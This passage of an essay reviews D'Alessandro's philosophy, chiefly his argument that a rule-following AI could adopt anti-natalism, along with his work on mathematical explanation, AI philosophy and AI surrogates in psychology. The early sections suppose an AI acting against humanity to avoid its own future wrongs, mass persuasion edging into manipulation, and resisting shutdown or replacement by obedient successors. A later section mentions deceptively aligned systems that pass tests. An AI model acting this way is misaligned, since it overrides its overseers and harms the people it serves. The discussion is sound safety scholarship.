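Unruh's principle might also undermine the anti-natalist argument, depending on whether having a child raises anyone's risk. On one view it doesn't, because nobody exists before conception whose risk could rise. The reason against causing the child's pains would then be no stronger than a reason against allowing them, and if that is no stronger than a reason to confer a benefit, the harm-benefit asymmetry doesn't support step 3. On the other view it does, because someone who would otherwise never have felt pain now certainly will. Anyone who accepts step 2, and so thinks that parents can harm a child by creating it, will probably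 prefer the second view. D'Alessandro can therefore accept Unruh's reply and keep the anti-natalist argument, but only by taking a side in the long philosophical dispute over whether existing can be compared with never existing.

### Why the AI might not simply restrain itself

The obvious objection to worrying about an anti-natalist AI is that it would refuse to help create people, or switch itself off, and leave humans alone. Deontological rules are usually agent-relative, meaning that they forbid each agent to do certain things but don't tell it to minimise how often everyone does them. That is why most deontologists say that you may not kill one person to stop someone else from killing five. An AI with agent-relative rules presumably wouldn't kill people to stop them from having children. D'Alessandro accepts this, but sees two ways the AI could still be dangerous.

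An AI that follows deontological rules might act against humanity now to avoid committing much greater wrongs later. This could happen if its rule is to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence. Such an AI may expect people to use it to settle other galaxies or to create huge numbers of digital minds, which an anti-natalist would find abhorrent. D'Alessandro compares about 10¹⁰ people alive today with the 10²³ or 10³⁸ who might one day exist. Even the smaller estimate means ten trillion future people for every living person, and no ordinary extra weight on killing could outweigh that.

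In *Is Deontological AI Safe?*, a draft he posted on the Alignment Forum in May 2023, D'Alessandro conceded that this reading of the rules is not much in the spirit of mainstream deontology. In the journal version he instead names three philosophers, Heuer, Otsuka and Côté, who defend a duty to commit a smaller wrong now when this is necessary to avoid committing larger ones later. He also cites Christine Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant, on which a normally immoral act such as lying can be permissible if behaving well would make you a tool of evil.

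An AI might instead try to minimise its future wrongs without committing any in the process. Its actions would then depend on what it counted as wrong. An absolute ban on killing would prevent the worst outcomes, but D'Alessandro has already explained why absolute bans are hard to combine with decisions under risk.

Referees for the journal questioned whether an AI would think this way, since it could avoid doing wrong by shutting itself down. D'Alessandro replies that its makers might have removed that ability, perhaps because earlier systems kept switching themselves off. The AI might also expect its makers to replace it with a more obedient version, and feel responsible for what that version did. A referee compared the replacement to a human clone, whose crimes would not be the original person's fault. D'Alessandro thinks a lightly modified successor is more like the same person after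 brain surgery. If you knew that surgery would turn you into a murderous sadist, you would feel a special responsibility to prevent the murders.

Another objection is that an AI coerced into helping with procreation would do no wrong. D'Alessandro answers that he knows of no version of deontology that requires people to submit passively to coercion they can foresee and avoid. He admits that a willing successor is a harder case, because it is unclear whether the AI should regard the successor as itself.

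These replies show the scenario is coherent, but they don't make it likely. The AI would have to accept anti-natalism, try to minimise its total rule violations, take responsibility for its successors and decide that nothing milder would work. D'Alessandro mentions some milder options, such as offering to help extend human lives in return for a pause in creating new ones. He suspects such measures would be less reliable in the long run, but an AI with a strong rule against harming people might well accept the lower reliability.

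D'Alessandro's other argument assumes less about the moral theory. If it is wrong for me to kill innocent people, it seems odd to deny that the world is better when fewer people kill them. An AI that cares about its rules may therefore want humans to follow them too. Even if its rules forbid forcing anyone, they surely allow it to argue with people, and a superhumanly persuasive AI could argue for anti-natalism. He notes that it might have to convince only a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everyone else.

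If people freely chose to stop having children, the result would not obviously be a catastrophe. D'Alessandro thinks it would be one if a campaign by such an AI led to the choice, since a voluntary act of self-harm can still be a tragedy when someone chooses it under bad enough conditions. When a referee asked whether deontology would allow this kind of persuasion, he replied that good-faith persuasion is acceptable on any view, and that it is hard to draw a principled line between very skilful persuasion and manipulation.

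This is a fair point about individual conversations, but extinction would require almost everyone to stop having children, and many people badly want them. If the plan depended on leaders coercing those who still wanted children, an AI that foresaw this would be helping to bring about coercion, which most deontologists condemn.

### Consent, and lives that do not add up

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. This sounds safer because few people would agree to principles that require human extinction. But many contractualists also think it is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without consent, and nobody consents to being born. People who never exist have no rights, so staying childless wrongs nobody. Several philosophers have defended anti-natalism on these grounds.

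Much depends on which objections the AI considers reasonable. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that is completely certain of its principles, believes that anti-natalism follows from them, and might dismiss all human dissent as irrational. This is possible, but it would be a strange way to apply contractualism, which is centrally concerned with finding principles others can accept. He also cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who concluded in 2017 that contractualism offers no obvious moral objection to voluntary extinction. That conclusion would permit an AI to persuade people to stop reproducing, but wouldn't give it a reason to want to.

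The third kind of deontology is non-aggregative. John Taurek argued in 1977 that suffering doesn't add up across people, because nobody experiences the total. On this view there is no more moral reason to prevent a million deaths than to prevent one. Philosophers who agree have suggested several ways to choose between saving a few people and saving many: save the many anyway, toss a fair coin, toss a coin weighted by the numbers, or pick either group arbitrarily.

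D'Alessandro considers all of these unsafe. Saving the many works when the harms are of the same kind, but it gives an AI no way to weigh human lives against some different goal. With the weighted coin, an AI would almost never choose a global catastrophe over a single headache. But if the choice is between extinction and losing half the population, there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

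The coin example is flawed, however, because everyone who would die in the smaller disaster would also die in the larger one. Choosing the smaller disaster saves half of humanity and makes nobody worse off, so there is no conflict between people for a coin to settle, and someone who refuses to add up lives can still prefer it. D'Alessandro's broader complaint still holds, since these views give little guidance on comparing different kinds of harm. In response to a referee, he also discusses partial aggregation, on which many cases of paralysis can outweigh one death but no number of headaches can. Such a view does rank extinction as worse than a single death, but its safety depends on the rest of the theory.

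### Possible repairs

One fix is to add safety rules that override everything else. This faces the general problem with absolute prohibitions, and D'Alessandro also worries that the resulting set of rules might be incoherent. If the AI can satisfy its duty not to harm only by promoting anti-natalism, but a safety rule forbids promoting it, it is unclear what the AI should do.

Another option is to weaken the asymmetry, perhaps by counting harm only double, but the theory then starts to look like consequentialism. With the earlier numbers, a weight of 2 allows the parents to have their child, but it also allows a surgeon to kill one patient to save three, because three lives outweigh one life counted twice. Forbidding the surgery requires a weight of at least 3, which would also forbid the parents from having their child.

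D'Alessandro says it is unclear whether a principled adjustment could avoid this, but there may be one. The surgeon harms one person to benefit others, whereas most of the pains and pleasures that parents cause by having a child belong to the same life. A deontologist could give harms a heavy weight when they benefit other people and a lighter weight when the benefits go to the person harmed. This is no more arbitrary than using a single weight for everything, though it would need some account of consent and would not answer Benatar's separate argument that new people will go on to harm others.

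Libertarian deontology may be safer because it centres on people's ownership of themselves and their right not to be used or interfered with. Creating a child causes harm but doesn't obviously use the child, though some libertarians think it does. D'Alessandro also worries that strong property rights could protect someone who buys up all of a vital resource or engineers a deadly virus at home, and he doesn't see which libertarian principle would prevent catastrophes while leaving self-ownership intact.

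A reader of the May 2023 draft proposed something similar, a morality based on respecting the boundaries of individuals and groups. D'Alessandro replied that this had much in common with the libertarian tradition and suggested studying that literature before starting from scratch. He added that any such approach would have to address what counts as interference or domination.

Another reader argued that deontological rules are shortcuts suited to ordinary human situations, and that a very capable AI would meet stranger situations and find loopholes. The reader expected utilitarianism, the consequentialist theory that aims at the greatest total well-being, to be safer if implemented well. D'Alessandro agreed about the loopholes and wrote that we should expect surprises, because an AI's behaviour depends on how it interprets the concepts in its rules, weighs different violations and handles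 risk. He also agreed that the danger is smaller for a weak system with few options.

### A Kantian defence and some trained models

Sanwoolu (2025), a philosopher at the University of Kansas, is more optimistic about deontology. Under Kant's Formula of Universal Law, people should act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that they could will everyone to follow. Sanwoolu accepts that an AI lacks the free will that Kant thought moral agents need, but argues that it could still apply the test, as a child can tell the truth out of obedience. Kant's critics say his test doesn't specify which facts belong in a maxim. Sanwoolu answers that transformers, the networks behind language models, are sensitive to context in a way that can stand in for human judgment.

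Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini about Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini called this unethical because resources would run out if everyone did it. When Sanwoolu asked for other maxims, Gemini produced one that would likely fail the test, one that might pass or fail, and one that would probably pass. Sanwoolu admits that Gemini was reasoning about consequences rather than duty, but finds its sensitivity to context promising. The same answers can also support a more worrying conclusion, because the verdict on the same act depended on how Gemini described it.

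Sanwoolu asks whether an AI can follow Kant but does not address whether one that did might favour extinction. Kant's test might offer some protection, because if everyone followed the maxim "never have children", there would soon be nobody left to follow it. But it is far from clear that Kant had this kind of contradiction in mind, and D'Alessandro cites one philosopher who finds considerable support for anti-natalism in Kant.

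Researchers have now experimented with training models to follow ethical theories. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, started with a small language model that did whatever users asked and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They wrote four constitutions: deontological, consequentialist, virtue-ethical and "subordinate", which told the model to defer to humans. Another model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite answers, and the researchers trained copies of the small model on 500 rewritten answers to harmful requests and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

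All four versions became much safer. The virtue-ethical model did best, the deontological and consequentialist ones were about equal, and the subordinate one came last. Even the worst of the models trained only on harassment or only on illegal requests gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The training also affected the models' answers to 360 test items, where deontological models tended to agree with deontological statements and consequentialist models with utilitarian ones.

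This doesn't test D'Alessandro's argument. Any decent moral theory rules out helping with harassment, and he is worried about what a far more capable system would do when its principles have strange implications. The constitution has the gap he describes. It forbids murder outright and forbids breaking a rule to prevent wrongs by others, but it doesn't settle whether a model may break a rule to prevent its own later wrongs, and it allows for exceptions in catastrophic circumstances. Del Pinal and colleagues did not ask their models about procreation or have them act on their principles over a long task. Either experiment would give better evidence of whether the gap matters.

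### From three theories to morality in general

D'Alessandro concludes that his arguments cast doubt on moral alignment in general as a way to reduce existential risk. He reasons that deontology looked like the most promising option, so if it fails, the others probably will too. This inference is too quick, even if deontology is the most promising theory to give an AI. He also counts an AI that learns to imitate ordinary moral judgments as morally aligned, and his three case studies provide little evidence about that kind of AI.

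Today's language models are much closer to that kind of AI than to one that deduces its duties from a few axioms, so they may well share our reluctance to act on extreme conclusions. They learn from human writing, which includes some anti-natalist philosophy but far more writing by people who love their children. Developers then train them further on judgments about which answers are good or bad.

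Imitating human judgment doesn't guarantee safety, however. Later training can change a model's values, and a model can express ordinary moral views without acting on them. An AI might also move beyond common-sense morality by reflecting on it. In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined a benevolent superintelligence that becomes an anti-natalist after carefully studying human values. D'Alessandro found that scenario plausible in the forum draft. The AI could reach this view by taking our concern about suffering more seriously than we do, even if no programmer had installed a harm-benefit asymmetry.

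## His writing on explanation and on what language models can do

D'Alessandro's writing on explanation is mostly about mathematics. He describes explanation and understanding as recurring themes in his work on science, and four of the five items under his name in the PhilSci Archive (2025), an online collection of philosophy of science papers, are about mathematics.

Mathematicians often distinguish a proof that only shows that something is true from one that also shows why. You can prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one at a time. If you pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, you get fifty pairs that each total 101, and you can see why the sum is 5,050. D'Alessandro and Ellen Lehet defend a "noetic" account of explanation, on which a piece of mathematics is explanatory if and only if it produces the right type of understanding. According to the abstract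 on PhilPeople, they criticise an earlier noetic account that equates this understanding with having well-organised mental schemas, and propose their own. D'Alessandro has also argued that mathematical explanation does not always depend on proofs.

### Explaining AI systems

His work touches on explaining AI in *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety* (2025), a survey with Kirk-Giannini of safety research to which philosophers have contributed or could contribute. The survey covers four directions:

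- Ethical AI aims to give AI systems human goals, values and ethical principles.
- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems even when they become much more capable than their designers.
- Interpretability tries to make the workings of complex machine-learning models understandable.
- Corrigibility research looks for ways to ensure that powerful AI systems will not resist shutdown or modification.

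D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe AI safety as a field focused on mitigating the harms that AI systems cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that a definition along these lines is in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk about their work.

D'Alessandro's doubts about moral alignment concern ethical AI. Interpretability could help where good behaviour is not enough evidence of alignment. A deceptively aligned system, for example, would pass its tests, so its makers might have to look inside it to find the problem.

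Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, describes two main ways of looking inside a language model. If a model lied about its plans, researchers using mechanistic interpretability would search for the neurons and circuits that produced the lie. Those using representation interpretability would search for a broad pattern of activity that goes with deception, without tracing every step. The group calls the mechanistic approach precise but impractical and the representation approach practical but imprecise, and thinks that neither yet gives a complete understanding of a model.

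Experts disagree about how much to expect from mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says the field could give greater assurance about how AI systems will behave, while AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is sceptical. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) acknowledges serious criticisms of the field's methods and results, and argues that philosophers can help.

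They could, for example, clarify what counts as explaining a model. A complete list of a model's billions of numerical settings wouldn't explain it, because nobody would understand the model better after reading the list. D'Alessandro and Lehet's account would imply the same if it applied outside mathematics. But understanding can't be the only test, because a simple and satisfying story about a model may be false, and for safety a false story could be worse than none.

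### Searching 5,000 papers for explanations

D'Alessandro has also used AI to study explanation. Philosophers who study how mathematicians work usually rely on a few case studies, and they may be tempted to choose cases that suit their theories. Some have instead counted words in large collections of papers. But mathematicians use "explain" more often for explaining a term, a calculation or a choice of notation than for explaining why a theorem is true. Word counts also miss mathematicians who want an explanation but don't use the word, such as one who calls a proof "too magical".

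A language model can use the context to tell these cases apart. In *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, D'Alessandro (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 5,000 papers from arXiv, an online archive where mathematicians post their work. He included a description of mathematical explanation and a long extract from an encyclopedia article on the subject in the prompt, and asked for relevant passages with quotations and page numbers. Gemini processed the papers in 200 runs of 25, which took about 24 hours. It also wrote the code that automated the runs.

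At first, Gemini included too many weak examples, often flagging passages that only called something "nice" or "instructive". When D'Alessandro told it to remove the weak examples, it usually reproduced the whole list. He then asked Gemini to write a better filtering prompt, and it wrote one with instructions to remove at least 50–60% of the examples and any doubtful case. This worked much better and left about 1,250 examples from 735 papers. D'Alessandro estimates that 20% of these are clear cases of explanation, 60% are borderline and 20% are poor. More rounds of filtering didn't remove the poor ones, and he doesn't know why. Gemini's references were accurate every time he spot-checked them, so the errors he found were mostly bad judgments about real passages.

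He then assumed that the papers divide in the same proportions as the examples. A fifth of 735 is about 150 papers, so around 3% of the 5,000 contain a clear claim about explanation. Including borderline cases raises this to about 12%. Philosophers had disagreed about how common such claims are. Mark Steiner wrote in 1978 that mathematicians "routinely" distinguish explanatory proofs from others, while Michael Resnik and David Kushner wrote in 1987 that mathematicians "rarely" describe themselves as explaining. D'Alessandro finds his numbers unsurprising, because much of mathematics consists of calculations and variations on standard arguments. He thinks it matters more whether explanation influences research when it does come up, and he is confident that it does.

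The 3% figure is rough. A fifth of 1,250 examples is 250, so the figure would be 5% if every clear example came from a different paper. The 3% estimate also depends on one philosopher's judgment of which examples are clear, and he reports no systematic count of the cases Gemini missed.

The sample may also be narrower than it looks. D'Alessandro describes it as a random selection from about 80,000 papers, but the 21 papers from it in his reference list all have archive numbers from March 2000 to March 2001. That would be surprising if the sample covered many years and he drew his examples evenly from it, so the results may mostly describe mathematics from around 2000.

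### Fields and theories

D'Alessandro compared fields by dividing each field's share of the papers with examples by its share of all 5,000 papers. A score of 1 means a field contributed as many as expected. Logic and set theory scored highest at 1.32, followed by combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, at 1.19. Geometry, algebra and analysis were all close to 1, topology scored 0.88, and probability and statistics came last at 0.77. The highest and lowest scores mean little because the numbers are small. For example, logic contributed about 18 papers when the expected number was 14.

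These figures don't match Gemini's own summary, which listed topology among the fields with the most appeals to explanation, and logic among those with fewer. This is a reason to be cautious about another of Gemini's observations, that analysts, number theorists and logicians more often explain why a method works or fails than why a theorem is true. D'Alessandro is probably right that this observation is new and worth following up, but someone should check it against the papers first.

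He also asked Gemini which philosophical theory best fits the examples. Unificationists think that we explain facts by deriving many of them from a few patterns of argument. Ontic theorists think that an explanation identifies the objective facts on which the result depends. Gemini found many examples that fit each theory, but also some that fit neither well. For instance, mathematicians sometimes value a new proof because it is simpler, even if the old one already identified the relevant facts. Gemini's final answer was either a mixture of theories or an account based on how explanations help people understand.

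That conclusion is close to D'Alessandro and Lehet's view but supports it only weakly. Gemini was prompted to look for passages about insight and understanding why, so a theory based on understanding would be expected to fit what it found. D'Alessandro did try to avoid favouring his own position by using someone else's encyclopedia article.

D'Alessandro thinks one of Gemini's suggestions is both new and promising. Mathematicians often look for an "obstruction", a feature that prevents a construction or a proof from working, and the suggestion is that finding one can be a way of explaining. He knows of no philosopher who has written about this at length.

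He was less impressed when he asked for a new theory. Gemini proposed "Explanatory Resonance Theory", according to which mathematicians explain a fact by bringing it into resonance with a broader framework. D'Alessandro objects that "resonance" is a vague metaphor for almost any connection that might help someone understand. Gemini's answers to further questions were fluent and reasonable but standard. This was one conversation with a model from the first half of 2025, and Google has since reached Gemini 4, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

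### Whether to trust a model's mathematics

D'Alessandro is optimistic about these methods and encourages other philosophers to use them. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, are much more wary of relying on language models, though they write about proofs. They argue that a proof from a model cannot give the kind of justification mathematicians expect, however reliable models become.

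One of their reasons comes from a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. In the puzzle, an imaginary operation called "quus" gives the same results as "plus" until the total passes some enormous number, and different results after that. No finite set of smaller sums can show which operation someone has learned. A model also learns from finitely many examples, so its concepts might match ours in every case we have checked and differ in the next. The same is true of people, but Tanswell and Berg reply that humans share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge.

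Their other reason is that people are bad at checking a machine's work. Mathematicians know the kinds of mistakes other mathematicians make, whereas a model can make a mistake anywhere, even in a routine step, and present it confidently. As models improve, errors become rarer and people find it harder to stay alert for them.

An obvious answer is to have a program such as Lean check the proof. The proof must then be in a formal language, and Tanswell and Berg worry that a model translating it might change the theorem or make it trivial. This is a real danger when the model translates everything. But if mathematicians write the formal statement of the theorem themselves, the model can supply the formal proof and Lean can check it. People still have to check that the statement is right, which is usually far less work than checking the proof. On the noetic account, however, a formal proof that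 nobody can follow could establish a theorem without explaining it.

Tanswell and Berg's demand for certainty is not a problem for D'Alessandro's study, which can tolerate some errors and gives page numbers that readers can check. Their practical worries do apply, because Gemini counted "nice" as a sign of an explanation, which showed that its criteria differed from D'Alessandro's, and he had to judge more than 500 pages of mostly plausible examples.

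### Why models produce weak philosophy

D'Alessandro returned to the question of originality in "LLMs as Philosophers: What Can They Do? Why Aren't They Better?", a chapter in Grasshoff, Simons and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Science with Large Language Models?*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he thinks that language models discuss ideas and evaluate arguments at a high level but are conspicuously bad at producing interesting original philosophy. He rejects the explanations that they can't invent concepts and that they can't really reason. The corpus study gives some support for rejecting them. In it, Gemini reasoned well about existing theories and easily invented the concept of explanatory resonance, though the concept wasn't very good.

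He suggests that the problem lies in how developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The technique works best in domains like mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check the answer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives the example of adding up the primes below 20. A program can confirm that the answer is 77 and reward the model, whereas someone has to judge whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and complete. Original philosophy is even harder to score, because experts disagree about which ideas are good and an argument can be valuable even if its conclusion is false.

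This training might fail to improve a model's philosophy, or it might make it worse. Inspecting Intelligence's blog post *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* explores the second possibility. Training on checkable answers could narrow the range of ideas a model produces. It could also discourage the model from admitting uncertainty, since declining to answer typically scores no higher than a wrong answer. The post proposes comparing versions of a model from different stages of training, and its author knows of nobody who has done so. This would also be a good test of D'Alessandro's idea.

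METR's experience with AI research fits his diagnosis. Models can now complete long tasks with checkable answers, but METR staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. The design of an evaluation, like a philosophical idea, is hard to score automatically. D'Alessandro's explanation that reinforcement learning is to blame is plausible, but this evidence doesn't prove it. It is also plausible that models lack good examples of expert judgment to learn from.

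AI's weakness at philosophy could matter for safety. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith discusses the common feeling that alignment is hard partly because philosophy is hard. If so, researchers who hand alignment work to AI will need it to be good at philosophy too. Even if AI became good at philosophy, some philosophers would have a reason to keep doing their own work. In an August 2026 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter suggested that working something out for oneself may have a value that outweighs any gain in efficiency.

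### Language models in psychological research

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion and colleagues noted that models such as GPT can make human-like judgments in several domains, and explored when they might replace participants in psychological research. D'Alessandro, Jacqueline Harding, Robert Long and Nicholas Laskowski replied in a letter, *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), that human subjects are in various ways indispensable to research on moral psychology.

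One difficulty is that researchers can know that a model matches people only by studying people. A good match on old questions may not carry over to new ones, which are usually the reason for running a study. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also warns against treating a model as the average human. Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, add that models may systematically misrepresent certain groups.

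D'Alessandro later wrote a chapter on the subject, *AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research*, with Jessica Thompson, an experimental psychologist at Oxford. They discuss the benefits and drawbacks of using models as substitutes, and include generating, screening and refining preliminary hypotheses among the most promising uses. The psychologists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest are more critical. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, they warn that research based on AI models will never be an adequate substitute for understanding human thought.

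Screening is compatible with the earlier letter if people still take part in the final study. A team with fifty ideas might try them all on a model and then test the best five on human volunteers. The human tests would reveal any of the five that were wrong about people. But if the team had wrongly dropped one of the other forty-five because of the model's results, it would probably never find out unless it also tested a few of those on volunteers.
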